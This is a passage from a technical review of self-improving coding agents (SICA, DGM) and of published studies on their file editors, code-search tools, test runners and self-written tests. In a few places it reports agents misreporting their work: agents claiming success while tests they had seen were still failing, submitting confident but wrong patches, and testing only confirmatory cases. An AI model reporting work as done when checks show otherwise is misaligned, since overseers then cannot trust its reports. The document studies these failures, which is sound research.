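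Update 7, edit verification, tracks the state of files, so it can catch edits based on an outdated view of a file. Hashline's codes can also catch these edits, and string replacement can catch some of them without an added mechanism.

The scores don't show clearly which of these updates worked. Robeyns and colleagues left trivial edits and complete overwrites out of SICA's file-editing benchmark and scored each result by how close it came to the target. The starting agent already scored 0.82, so there was little room to improve.

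| Version | File-editing score | Average cost per problem, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.82 | $1.91 |
| 1, Smart Editor | 0.87 | $1.71 |
| 2, Quick Overwrite Tool | 0.92 | $2.45 |
| 3, Diff-Enhanced Smart Editor | 0.82 | $1.84 |
| 4, Simplified DiffVerifier Tests | 0.88 | $2.70 |
| 6, Input Normalizer | 0.96 | $2.21 |
| 7, Enhanced File Edit Verification | 0.92 | $2.15 |
| 15, last version | 0.91 | $1.70 |

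The Input Normalizer version has the highest score of the run. But version 4 only tidied up the agent's own tests, which shouldn't affect its editing, yet it scored 0.06 higher than version 3. (The two may also have had different parents.) A difference of 0.04 or 0.05 between two rows therefore means very little. Costs are just as erratic. The Quick Overwrite Tool was supposed to save tokens, but the average problem cost 43% more than in the round before.

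There is better evidence that SICA used its new editors on itself. In the self-improvement run that Robeyns and colleagues published, the agent successfully calls a tool named `diff_patch_edit` four times, first to repair a failing test and then to update its documentation. The starting agent had no such tool, so the agent was writing its next version with an editor it had gained since the start.

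### Agents 6 and 24

DGM's agents 6 and 24 allow finer editing in different ways. Agent 6, which solved 23.3% of its tasks, has an `edit` command with three modes (whole file, line and token), while agent 24, which solved 40.5%, uses the string replacement described above.

Agent 6's line mode is reasonable. It can insert, delete or replace lines by number, and it applies multiple changes from the bottom of the file up so that one change doesn't shift the line numbers for the next. But it always loses the line break at the end of the file.

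The token mode is more dangerous because the code passes the "token", which can be any text the model specifies, to Python's `replace` function without counting how often it occurs.

| The old text occurs | Agent 6, token mode | Agent 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Replaces it | Replaces it |
| Several times | Replaces every occurrence | Returns an error, writes nothing |
| Never | Saves the file unchanged and reports success | Returns an error, writes nothing |

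One of agent 6's own tests changes 42 to 100 in a short file. The test passes because 42 occurs there only once. In a file that also contains 142, the same edit would turn it into 1100. Renaming the variable `user` would also change the first half of `username`. The behavior in the last row of the table may be just as harmful, since a model that gets the old text wrong receives a message that the file "has been successfully edited" and moves on. The token action called "insert" does the same as "replace" and overwrites the text that it should have added to.

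In Agent 6, a function named `validate_context` checks each line or token edit before the editor saves it. It rejects an edit if the old and new files are less than 30% similar, or if the number of lines has changed by more than half. It then compares the first three lines of the two files, and the last three, and rejects the edit if either pair is less than 70% similar.

This rules out some perfectly ordinary edits. Say a file begins with `import os`, `import re` and `import sys`, which come to 30 characters with the line breaks between them, and the model inserts a three-line copyright notice of 60 characters per line above them. The first three lines of the new file now have 182 characters. Python computes similarity as twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number in both texts, so even if all 30 characters found a match, the result would be

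2 × 30 / (30 + 182) = 0.28

and the editor would refuse the edit. Meanwhile, a change in the middle of a long file can delete a quarter of the code and still pass.

Zhang and colleagues print the suggestion that fits agent 6's code under agent 24's heading. The suggestion was to check that the code around the edited region stays intact, but agent 6 wrote a weaker check that looks at the two ends of the file. The suggestion also mentioned comparing the edited lines with the code that the model expected to find there. Agent 6 left out this comparison, which is built into string replacement and would have caught most of the problems above.

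The scores aren't directly comparable, so the 17-point difference may not be entirely due to the editors. Agent 6 solved 14 of 60 tasks (23.3%), while agent 24 solved 81 of 200 (40.5%). To qualify for the larger set, agent 24 must have solved at least 25 of the first 60 tasks, at least 11 more than agent 6.

The bigger problem is that the two agents started from different editors. Git's labels for the editor file confirm that agent 24's change is step 3 of the winning lineage, so agent 24 had already inherited line-range viewing and the patch check. Agent 6 modified the starting agent's editor and still had to view whole files, a restriction that lowered SWE-agent's solve rate by 5.3 percentage points. Based on the printed code, agent 24's editor is almost certainly safer, but a fair test of its value would put both editors into the same agent, and DGM's archive doesn't contain that comparison.

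### The repair that lost the top of the file

The Polyglot agent got most of its editor in a single step. The diagnosis prompt for that run may have helped to suggest file editing, because it explains how to format a tool's arguments with an example called `edit_line_ranges`. The agent didn't adopt an argument of that name.

The next step changed how insertion works. The table shows where a new line X ends up in a file with three lines, A, B and C.

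| Line number given | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Error | Error |
| 1 | X A B C | A X B C |
| 2 | A X B C | A B X C |
| 3 | A B X C | A B C X |
| 4 | A B C X | A B C X |

At first, each of the four valid line numbers inserted text at a different place. The code subtracted 1 from the line number because Python counts list positions from 0. The new code drops the subtraction, so it inserts text after the given line. This is a common convention, but it needs 0 as a valid number for the top of the file. Now 3 and 4 do the same thing, and no valid number inserts text at the top. To add an import above the first line, the model has to use string replacement on that line or overwrite the file.

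The change may not have fixed the underlying confusion, because it left the tool's description of the argument as the "line number where to insert text", which could mean before or after that line. A clearer description would probably have been enough. The agent wrote no tests for this editor in either step, and a test that inserted a line at the top would have caught the mistake.

The undo command can erase changes that the model made through the shell. The editor saves a copy of the old file each time it writes, but not when the model changes the file through the shell. Undo restores the latest copy, so if the model edits a file with the editor, changes it again with `sed` and then runs undo, both changes are lost.

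### What happens after a bad edit

String replacement ensures an edit goes in the right place, but the new text can still be wrong. DGM's editors save it either way and report success. SWE-agent's editor first runs a linter, which checks for errors such as a missing bracket or wrong indentation. If the edit introduces a serious error, the editor discards it, shows the model the error along with the code before and after, and prompts it to try again.

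Yang and colleagues added the linter because they had often seen models edit the same code repeatedly after introducing a syntax error. Even with the linter, 51.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's runs on the full benchmark contained at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance dropped to 57.2%. A model that classified the agent's failures on the smaller set of 300 tasks attributed 23.4% of them to a cascade of failed edits.

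They also measured what each part of the editor contributed. All of the following results are for GPT-4 Turbo on the same 300 tasks.

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full interface | 54 (18.0%) |
| Edit command without the linter | 45 (15.0%) |
| No edit command | 31 (10.3%) |
| Plain shell, without SWE-agent's commands | 33 (11.0%) |

Without the edit command, the model had to overwrite files from the shell or use `sed`, which is awkward for changes of several lines. Neither method shows the result. The agent did no better than with a plain shell, even though it still had SWE-agent's search commands and file viewer. The drop from 54 tasks to 31 is too large to be chance, though the nine-task difference with the linter could partly be chance.

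This experiment is the closest hand-made equivalent of DGM's first editing steps, since DGM's starting agent also had a choice between overwriting files and working in the shell. However, the experiment used a weaker model than DGM did, and models that make fewer editing mistakes have less to gain from a good editor. Gemini 3 Flash solved 80% to 95% of nwyin's tasks with plain string replacement and a single attempt. For GPT-4 Turbo, the edit command alone increased the number of solved tasks by 14 out of 300, and the linter, which neither of DGM's winning lineages added, increased it by another nine.

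## Tools for finding code: search, extracts and symbol locators

An agent has to find the right lines of code before it can edit them. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of Django with 367,000 lines of code, or about 3.7 million tokens at 10 tokens per line. In 64.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, the correct solution changes only one function.

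The code-finding tools that SICA added combine two ways of searching, by text and by structure.

### Text and structure

A text search prints every line that contains a given string. The classic program for this is grep, and ripgrep is a faster alternative that searches whole folders. A structural search first parses the code into an abstract syntax tree (AST), whose nested parts are functions, classes, calls and so on, and then looks for parts of the right kind. If an agent wants to know where a project defines `parse_date`, a text search for that name also prints every line that calls the function, while a structural search can return only the definition.

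| Place | Line of code | Text search for the name | Structural search for definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| `dates.py`, line 12 | `# parse_date ignores time zones` | Match | No match (comment) |
| `dates.py`, line 13 | `def parse_date(text):` | Match | Match |
| `forms.py`, line 88 | `due = parse_date(raw)` | Match | No match (call) |

The text search returns three lines, and the model has to work out which one is the definition. That is easy with three, but a common name can have hundreds of matches. The search also finds longer names, such as `parse_date_range`.

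A model can avoid most of this by searching for `def parse_date(`. This works for most Python functions, which is one reason text search is hard to improve on. It fails if the project creates the function by assignment, as in `parse_date = make_parser("date")`, and other languages need other patterns. The syntax tree also records where a function ends, so a tool can return the whole function instead of its first line.

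If twelve classes each have a method named `save`, parsing the code finds all twelve definitions but doesn't show which one the call `order.save()` runs. A language server can often work this out from imports and types.

*Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) compared grep with a language server by having Claude Opus 4.8 list every call to each of five functions in Requests, a Python library. With grep, 24% of the calls the model listed were wrong, compared with none when it used the language server. The model missed about a third of the real calls with either tool, which Xu blames on its lack of thoroughness.

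The benefit of the language server depended on how distinctive the function's name was. When the model used grep to find calls to `parseAccept` in Hono, a web framework, only 7% of the calls it listed were real. For `decodeBase64`, all of them were real, so the language server provided no benefit.

### SICA's four steps

SICA's starting agent could search from the shell, but its tool for reading code loaded whole files into the context window. The Code Context Summarizer (update 5) uses ripgrep to extract and summarise the relevant code, so the agent has much less to read. In a 2,000-line file, a match with ten lines on either side takes about 210 tokens, compared with 20,000 for the whole file. However, ripgrep doesn't distinguish between definitions, calls and comments.

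The AST Symbol Locator (update 9) removes those false matches by looking for definitions in the syntax tree. (A symbol is anything named in the code, such as a function, class or variable.) A simple locator can be slow, though, because the definition could be in any file and it has to parse them all. Lin and colleagues needed 133 seconds to map Django, while SICA's agents had only 300 seconds for an entire task. Parsing alone would be quicker, since the map also includes calls, imports and inheritance.

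The Hybrid Symbol Locator (update 12) avoids most of the parsing. It works in two stages:

1. ripgrep finds the places where the name occurs.
2. The parser checks these candidates and keeps the definitions.

In the example above, the locator would parse two files instead of the whole project. The text filter shouldn't lose any definitions, because a definition has to contain the name it defines. The filter can miss names that a program creates only while it runs, but those names don't appear as definitions in the syntax tree either.

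Update 14 goes further and parses only the relevant regions of a file. This saves time on long files, but much less than skipping thousands of files does. It can also make the tool miss definitions. For example, Python's parser rejects an indented method cut out of its class unless the tool corrects the indentation first.

### The symbol-location benchmark

Robeyns and colleagues scored these tools on a benchmark that SICA had built at their prompting. Each task gives the agent a place in a Python repository where the code uses a symbol, and the agent must report the file, line and column of the symbol's definition.

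| Version | Symbol score | Average time per problem, all benchmarks | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.35 | 130.2 s | $1.91 |
| 5, Code Context Summarizer | 0.31 | 134.8 s | $2.17 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 128.5 s | $2.03 |
| 9, AST Symbol Locator | 0.40 | 126.3 s | $2.03 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 107.0 s | $1.77 |
| 11 | 0.43 | 129.6 s | $2.25 |
| 12, Hybrid Symbol Locator | 0.38 | 103.9 s | $1.58 |
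| 13 | 0.40 | 113.3 s | $1.66 |
| 14, Optimized AST Parsing | 0.34 | 117.1 s | $2.20 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 114.5 s | $1.70 |

The rise from 0.33 to 0.40 at version 9 is weak evidence on its own that the locator helped. Robeyns and colleagues don't give the number of tasks in the benchmark, but if there were 50, chance alone could easily move a score by seven points. The scores over more versions are more convincing, because no version before the locator scored above 0.35 and six of the seven from version 9 onwards scored at least 0.38. The summariser had no visible effect on this score.

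Version 12 scored lower than versions 10 and 11, but it was the fastest and cheapest of the whole run, so SICA probably built on it. With the four benchmarks weighted equally, SICA's utility formula gives average scores, times and costs a combined value of 0.670 for version 12, 0.667 for version 10 and 0.643 for version 11. This estimate is rough because it ignores the penalty for timeouts, but update 14 edits a file called `hybrid_symbol_locator.py`, so its parent must have had the hybrid locator. The same estimate gives 0.657 for version 14, which is lower than version 12. If the estimate is right, version 15 also started from version 12 and never had the targeted parsing.

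Even the best symbol score is low for a task that code editors do routinely. Robeyns and colleagues attribute this to poor data. Some target symbols belong to external libraries that weren't installed, so the agent couldn't locate them and the highest possible score was below 1. The researchers also suggest that the locator may have exploited their benchmarks being mostly in Python. A locator that only parses Python wouldn't work on a Rust or Java project.

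A bigger problem is that the benchmark's expected answers are exactly what a symbol locator returns. The score shows that the tool works, but bug reports rarely identify the symbol at fault, and finding a definition is only one step in a repair.

### Earlier tools built by people

AutoCodeRover, a repair agent from 2024, already let a language model search code by its syntax tree. It combines this search with spectrum-based fault localisation, which compares the code that runs in passing and failing tests (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026, *Code Isn't Memory*).

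Aider's repository map gives the model an overview of the code before it searches. As Xu explains, a parser called tree-sitter extracts the signatures of functions and classes, which are their names and arguments without the code inside. Aider then ranks them by a method similar to PageRank, Google's original way of ranking web pages by their links. It fills the map up to a token limit, starting with the symbols that the rest of the project refers to most. SICA's summariser also replaces whole files with extracts, but it selects the extracts by text search.

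Language servers are the closest match for the symbol benchmark. They let a programmer jump to a symbol's definition, which is the same task as the benchmark's, with the same starting point. They can also list every place that uses a symbol, as *SWE-Master* (2026) describes. Microsoft introduced the protocol they use so that each programming language would need only one server, which would work with any code editor.

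Several agents now offer models the same symbol-lookup functions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent whose `find_symbol` tool looks up definitions by full or partial name. Its `find_referencing_symbols` tool finds the code that uses them. Serena, an open-source toolkit, has tools with the same names and supports more than 40 programming languages.

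SICA's locator therefore meets the same need as older tools and, like some of them, uses syntax trees. Its two-stage search is a sensible shortcut for an agent that starts each task without an index.

### Text search with stronger models

A strong model may not need any of this. Lin and colleagues gave two agents the same model, GPT-5.1-codex, and had them name the functions to change in 274 SWE-bench tasks. LocAgent searches a graph of the project's files, classes and functions, while OpenAI's Codex uses ripgrep. Codex's top five answers included every correct function in 83.2% of the tasks, compared with 59.5% for LocAgent. The agents differ in much more than their search tools, so the result doesn't show that graphs are harmful, but the graph clearly didn't make up for the other differences.

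In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of structural information by leaving Codex unchanged and adding comments to the code that stated structural facts, such as which functions call the one below. Codex could then find these facts by ordinary text search. Its success rate rose from 83.2% to 85.4%, or six more tasks, and it needed slightly fewer tool calls but used 9.9% more input tokens. Its results also varied less, with the standard deviation over ten repeats of 50 tasks falling from 4.3 percentage points to 2.2. More detailed comments, which also covered configuration and data flow, increased token use further but did not help Codex find more functions on these tasks.

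Bhola and colleagues report a larger benefit from an index that combines a call graph with two kinds of text retrieval. They tested it in SuperCoder, their company's agent, on 91 tasks with Claude Opus 4.7.

| Agent | A correct file among the first five | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCoder with the index | 84.5% | 50.4% | $2.30 |
| SuperCoder without the index | 44.3% | 41.9% | $2.84 |
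| OpenCode, which uses ripgrep | 75.3% | 45.3% | $2.92 |

The improvement from adding the index to SuperCoder is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). However, the version without the index was a weak example of text search. It still had grep, but it found the right files far less often than OpenCode did with the same model, perhaps because its makers had designed it to work with an index. The indexed version's lead over OpenCode is smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.087). The index helped most with finding files when the solution changed three or more of them, though this result comes from a small subset of the tasks. It fits the idea that a call graph helps agents follow a change through a project.

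Other indexes search by meaning instead of structure. They turn each piece of code into an embedding, a list of numbers, and return the pieces whose numbers are closest to those of the query. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding search with BM25, a standard formula that ranks files by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. A bug report about the data library pandas shows how sensitive BM25 is to wording. The original title said that `DataFrame.reset_index` didn't work "as docs state", and the words "DOC" and "docs" moved documentation files up the BM25 ranking, where the right file came eighth. When a model rewrote the report to describe the faulty behaviour, BM25 ranked the right file first, but the file fell from first to seventh in the embedding search.

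Embeddings modestly outperformed BM25 across four sets of Python tasks. Xue and colleagues then had a language model read each query and guess which function names, modules and error terms the code might contain. With these guesses added to the query, BM25 matched or beat embeddings in all four sets. A coding agent does much the same when it chooses its own search terms and tries again after a poor result.

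The choice of search tool made little difference in a test with actual agents. The test compared a shell with grep, a word index, an embedding index and a system that chose between methods. Across 96 tasks, the share in which the agent edited exactly the right files varied by only about four percentage points. Changing the model had a much larger effect. On 30 tasks, the share ranged from 3% to 30% across four setups with three models.

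Xu's experiments suggest that structural search helps weaker models more. On six tasks that involved finding the file to change, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 26% fewer tokens with a language server than with grep, while Opus 4.8 used 6% more and Sonnet 4.6 118% more. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to be reliable. SICA relied mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older than all three, so a locator may have helped that model more than it would help a current one.

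For some edits, text search is the better tool at any level of ability. Xu had Opus 4.8 rename six functions that each appeared in several files. It succeeded every time with grep, but in only 67% of attempts with a language server that returned locations alone. Showing the code at each location raised this to 83%. One of the remaining failures involved a comment that still contained the old name. A language server leaves out comments by design, which helps when an agent is listing calls but not when it has to change every mention of a name. (The check for leftovers included a text search, so a stale comment counted as a failure.)

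Models don't always use the structural tools they have. When Xu offered both kinds of search, the three models used the language server for at most 6% of searches for the file to change, but for about half of searches for a function's calls. Lin and colleagues also found, in a 20-task pilot, that Codex rarely used an optional call-graph tool.

Commercial agents also tend to use text search. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that Claude Code finds files with grep and glob, which matches file names, and so avoids outdated indexes and "complex syntax trees". In *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a support reply says the agent mainly uses grep and file reading, though Cursor still keeps an index. GitHub, however, added search by meaning to its Copilot agent in March 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding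 agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026), tasks took 2% less time, with no change in quality.

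## Test runners and checks on the agent's own patch

After editing the code, an agent has to decide whether its patch is ready to submit. On SWE-bench it can't run the hidden tests that determine its score, so it has to rely on its own checks. These can answer three different questions:

- Is there a change at all? The diff shows this.
- Do the existing tests still pass? The agent can run the project's own tests, which only cover behaviour that somebody has already written a test for.
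- Does the patch solve the task? This takes a test that fails on the old code and passes on a correct fix, and the agent usually has to write it.

A patch can pass one of these checks and fail the next. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run but solved the task in only 44% of them. Wang, Wu and colleagues had ten coding agents build 73 software features in stages (*FeatureArc*, 2026). When the new behaviour worked, the agents had broken earlier behaviour in only 3.3% of features, so nearly all the failures involved the new behaviour, which existing tests don't cover.

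*TDAD* (2026) cites a study of 33,000 code changes that agents proposed on GitHub, in which regressions and failed automated checks were among the most common reasons for rejection. SWE-bench runs regression tests, but its leaderboards don't show those results separately.

### DGM's patch check

The first step of DGM's SWE-bench lineage checks only whether the patch changes a file that isn't a test. A function named `is_patch_valid` searches the diff for lines that begin with `+++ b/`, which name the changed files. It rejects the patch if the diff is empty, if it finds no such line, or if every file it finds is a test file. A file counts as a test if its path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`.

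After a rejection, the system restores the original code and starts a new conversation, for up to three attempts in total. The new conversation doesn't include the earlier attempts, only a note that they were empty or changed only tests, and that the model must change the main source code. If the third attempt also fails the check, the agent submits that patch anyway.

This rule is safe on SWE-bench. A patch that doesn't change the source code can't fix the bug, so another attempt costs money but can't lower the score. The function's weakness is that it recognises test files by comparing the patterns with the whole path from the top of the project.

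| Change | What it is | How the check treats it |
|---|---|---|
| `tests/queries/test_query.py` | Test | Test |
| `astropy/table/tests/test_table.py` | Test | Source code |
| `reproduce.py`, left over from debugging | Scratch script | Source code |
| Deletion of an obsolete source file, with no other edits | Source code | "No files modified" |

The second path has a `tests` folder and a file name that starts with `test_`, but the path itself starts with `astropy/`, so a patch that only edits this file would pass the check. Matching the patterns against each folder name and the file name would fix this.

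DGM had little chance to detect this because its first 60 SWE-bench tasks come from Django and Sphinx, which both keep their tests in a top-level `tests` folder, as does the agent's own repository. But the 140 extra tasks for the strongest agents include 22 from Astropy, an astronomy library that keeps its tests inside the package.

DGM's check would also cause problems when the code needs no change. *Confident and Wrong* applied the correct fix in advance and then asked four models to repair the bug. Each model edited the correct code in most of its 50 runs. The check would make this worse because it treats an unchanged repository as a failure and requires a change. That can't hurt an agent on SWE-bench, where every task needs a change, but outside the benchmark people do report bugs that somebody has already fixed.

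### The Polyglot test runner

In the Polyglot lineage, the agent's first step added a function that runs the project's tests after each attempt. It looks up the test commands for the language, runs them in the project folder and collects the output. If a command ends with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, the function runs the next one. Any other code stops the run and counts as a failure.

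At first, the report to the model contained rough counts and every output line containing `PASS`, `FAIL` or `ERROR`. The fourth step replaced this with parsers for three of the benchmark's six languages.

| Language | Lines the parser looks for | Error messages it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `PASSED`, `FAILED` or `ERROR`, together with a double colon | The line after an `ERROR` |
| JavaScript | Lines that begin with a check mark or a cross | Error lines after a failed test |
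| Rust | `... ok` or `... FAILED` | The first line of a failed test's output |
| C++, Go, Java | No parser, only a fallback counter | None |

The new report gives the pass rate, up to five error messages, the result of each test, and advice, such as to fix runtime errors first if tests crashed.

For Python, the new report is in some ways worse than the old one. The test program pytest marks a test `FAILED` if it ran and got a wrong result, and `ERROR` if it couldn't run properly. The parser collects messages only for `ERROR`. The old report copied pytest's summary lines, which usually include a short reason such as `AssertionError: 3 != 4`, but the new one leaves them out, so it shows the model that a test failed but not why.

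It may not even learn which test failed. Pytest identifies a test inside a class with a name such as `wordy_test.py::WordyTest::test_addition`. The parser takes the text after the first double colon, which is `WordyTest`, the name of the class. Every test in that class gets the same name, and each result overwrites the previous one in the list. (The pass and fail counts are still right.)

The JavaScript parser probably misses most results because it matches check marks only at the very start of a line, and Jest, the usual test program for these exercises, indents those lines.

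When a parser finds nothing, or the language has none, the fallback counter takes over. It counts `PASS` and `ok` as passes, and `FAIL` and `not ok` as failures, wherever those letters occur in the output. These are the results for some typical lines:

| Line of output | Passes counted | Failures counted |
|---|---|---|
| `ok 1 - adds two numbers` | 1 | 0 |
| `not ok 2 - divides by zero` | 1 | 1 |
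| `FAIL bookstore 0.002s` | 1 | 1 |
| `test result: ok. 0 passed; 0 failed` | 1 | 0 |

Since "not ok" contains "ok", the counter also records such a failure as a pass. If ten tests all fail this way, the report shows 10 passes out of 20, a pass rate of 50%. The usual test programs for C++, Go and Java don't normally print "not ok", but "ok" also occurs in words like "token" and "book". DGM first tests every new Polyglot agent on ten tasks, one of which is a bookshop exercise in Go.

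These miscounts rarely change which patch the agent submits, because the system uses the exit code to determine whether an attempt succeeded. But they do affect the advice in the report. If the pass count drops from one attempt to the next, the report includes the message "Recent changes caused regressions. Consider reverting some changes". The system has already restored the original code, so there is nothing to revert. The model also starts a new conversation for each attempt, and the report doesn't include the earlier patch, so nothing in the new conversation shows which changes the advice refers to.

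### Which tests the runner could reach

If the runner could run the benchmark's official tests, it would be far more useful, but DGM's Polyglot scores would be hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes a standard set-up in which a model sees the errors from the official tests once. An agent with three attempts and a report after each failure would see them twice before its last attempt.

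Zhang and colleagues say their agent never saw ground-truth test results. The code they published is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because the test runner executes whatever tests are in the project folder.

The documentation of HyperAgents, a later project with a similar test set-up, offers some evidence that DGM's agent did not have access to the official tests. After the agent finishes, the HyperAgents harness resets the repository to a separate version called `test_commit`, applies the agent's patch and only then runs the tests. A separate version would make little sense if the agent's copy already contained the same tests. According to its README, DGM uses the same name for the script that prepares the tasks and requires the same version of SWE-bench's code, so the two harnesses are probably related. DGM's runner therefore most likely had to work with tests that the agent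 wrote during the attempt.

If the agent wrote no tests, the result depended on the language. Pytest returns exit code 5 when it finds no tests. The runner treats that code as a failure, so a Python agent would use up all its attempts. The standard test commands for Go and Rust return 0 in that case, so the runner would report success for any Rust program that compiles, and the fallback counter would add a pass for the last line in the table above.

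C++ may have had a different problem. HyperAgents lists the C++ test procedure as separate shell lines, one of which is `cd build`, and DGM's runner starts a new process for each command. If DGM's table contains the same lines, `cd build` would not affect the next command, the build tool would look for the project in the wrong folder, and every C++ patch would fail.

Resetting the code between attempts also makes the pass counts hard to compare. The tests from the first attempt aren't part of the second, so a lower count may just mean that the model wrote fewer tests.

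### What a self-written test can tell

A test that fails before an edit and passes afterwards shows that the edit produced the behaviour the test checks for. The test may still check for the wrong behaviour or cover only part of the task.

The main difficulty is that the same model often writes both the patch and the test in the same conversation. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) gives the example of a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case fixes the function for non-empty lists and tests it with one, so the test passes and the bug remains. More tests by the same agent may not help, because it has no reason to think of the case it missed.

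In a real Django task, number 14765, the first patch checked an argument's type only if Python considered its value true, so it skipped the check for an empty list, which counts as false. A separate agent, which hadn't seen the patch, had written a test that required an error for an empty list, and the patch failed it. The repairing agent then changed the condition to cover every value except `None`.

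DGM's patch check has the same kind of blind spot. The agent wrote five tests for it, but all the test files in them are in a top-level `tests` folder, where the check works, not deeper in a project. One of the five tests also requires the check to reject a patch that only deletes a file, so the test would fail if somebody corrected that behavior.

*VerifierBench* (2026) calls this pattern "confirmatory self-testing". In that benchmark, agents write verifiers, programs that decide whether a solution to a task is correct. Some verifiers included a condition that the task didn't justify. In eight of 16 such cases, the agent had tested the verifier only with solutions that met the condition. For one Django task, the agent kept repairing its verifier until the good example passed and the bad one failed. Testing it with a solution that edited an `__init__.py` file would have exposed the problem,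 but the agent never did this. Testing with more bad solutions wouldn't have exposed it, since a verifier can reject a wrong solution for the wrong reason.

Numerical programs have a similar problem when an agent calculates the expected values itself. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed submissions for finite element analysis, a method for simulating things like stress in a structure. In 71 (28.5%), the program and the agent's reference calculation shared an error or an unchecked assumption. Other agents tested too few cases. One solver passed its own tests but failed when the mesh, the grid of small elements that the method divides an object into, was distorted.

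### Does writing tests raise the score?

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied agent-written tests in 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Their agent's only tool was a shell, and its standard prompt briefly recommended testing edge cases. Models varied widely in how often they wrote tests. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and wrote new test files in 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote new test files in 97.6%.

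Models solve different numbers of tasks for many reasons, so Chen and colleagues also varied the prompt while keeping the model the same. They asked two models to write at least one new test file and told two others not to write any.

| Model | New prompt | Tasks solved before, of 500 | Tasks solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
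| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 followed the new instruction to write tests. In 93.2% of all 500 tasks, it wrote tests where it had written none before. It solved 27 new tasks but no longer solved 27 others. Gemini followed the instruction less often, and its small drop in token use could be due to chance.

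The results don't rule out a small benefit from writing tests. Both models that were told to stop writing them solved slightly fewer tasks, and the confidence interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The prompts also covered only new test files, so the agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out code in the shell. The experiment therefore shows that new test files added little, but not that an agent can do without checking its work.

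The contents of these files may help explain this. All five models that wrote enough tests to analyse used more print statements than assertions, which compare a value with an expected result and fail if they differ. In the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 print statements and five assertions. Many of the "tests" were therefore a way to see what the program was doing, which a model can do just as well without a test file.

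### Is a passing self-test a good sign?

A passing self-test is only weak evidence that the agent's patch is correct, according to results from Wang and colleagues. Their 73 features have 263 stages in total, and every stage after a feature's first extends code that the agent wrote earlier. The agents never saw the hidden tests or their results. The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests. The rate across all stages was 50.4%, which implies a rate of about 44% for the remaining stages, a difference of about nine percentage points.

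Undetected mistakes then damaged later work. Agents passed the tests for a stage's new behaviour in 70.2% of cases when the previous stage had succeeded, but in only 22.6% when it had failed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Even the strongest agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, completed only 49.3% of the features, though it passed 83.6% of first stages.

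*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) looks at what agents did before 300 failed submissions. Nearly all of them had run tests, and 85.0% had run the project's own test suite. In 184 cases (61.3%), the last test run passed and the agent claimed success. The passing run was the project's suite in about half of these, and the agent's own script or a narrower selection of tests in the rest. (All 300 submissions failed, so these figures can't show how often a passing run comes before a success.)

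Some agents already had evidence that their patches were wrong. In at least 43 of the 300 cases, the agent's test output had named a test that later failed in grading, and the test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it. A better test runner wouldn't have helped in these cases, but a harness that blocks submission while a relevant test fails might have helped.

### Separating the tester from the repairer

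Tao and colleagues tried to make the tests more independent. One agent reads the bug report and writes a test without seeing any patch. The harness accepts the test only if it fails on the original code. A second agent then repairs the code and can revise its patch up to five times, but it can't change the test. If no test qualifies, the first patch is final.

This made the quality of the tests easy to measure. A useful test should fail on the original code and pass once the reference fix is in place. The table shows how often each source produced such a test. It also shows how many SWE-bench Verified tasks the same repair agent, based on the open model Qwen3.5-35B, solved with tests from each source.

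| Source of the tests | Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own tests | – | 69.4% |

The agent did worse with tests from the untrained Qwen model than with no tests. Bad tests made it revise patches towards the wrong behaviour. The rule that a test must fail on the original code didn't prevent this, since a test with a wrong expectation can fail on that code too. Separate conversations are therefore not enough if the model writes poor tests. This is a reason to be cautious about DGM's Polyglot runner, which relied on whatever tests o3-mini wrote and didn't require them to fail on the original code.

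A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 81.5% to 85.7% when it used tests it had written in a separate run. Some of that gain may come from the extra computation, because Tao and colleagues didn't give the agent without tests the same budget.

On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the gain almost disappeared. GPT-5.6 Sol's own tests raised its score from 61.6% to 62.3%, while feedback from the benchmark's tests raised it to 73.4%. The generated tests probably cover too little of what Pro tasks require, because each set focuses on one behaviour. A typical Pro task has three hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with one on Verified, and the averages are about 14 and three.

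## Several attempts at one task and the choice among them

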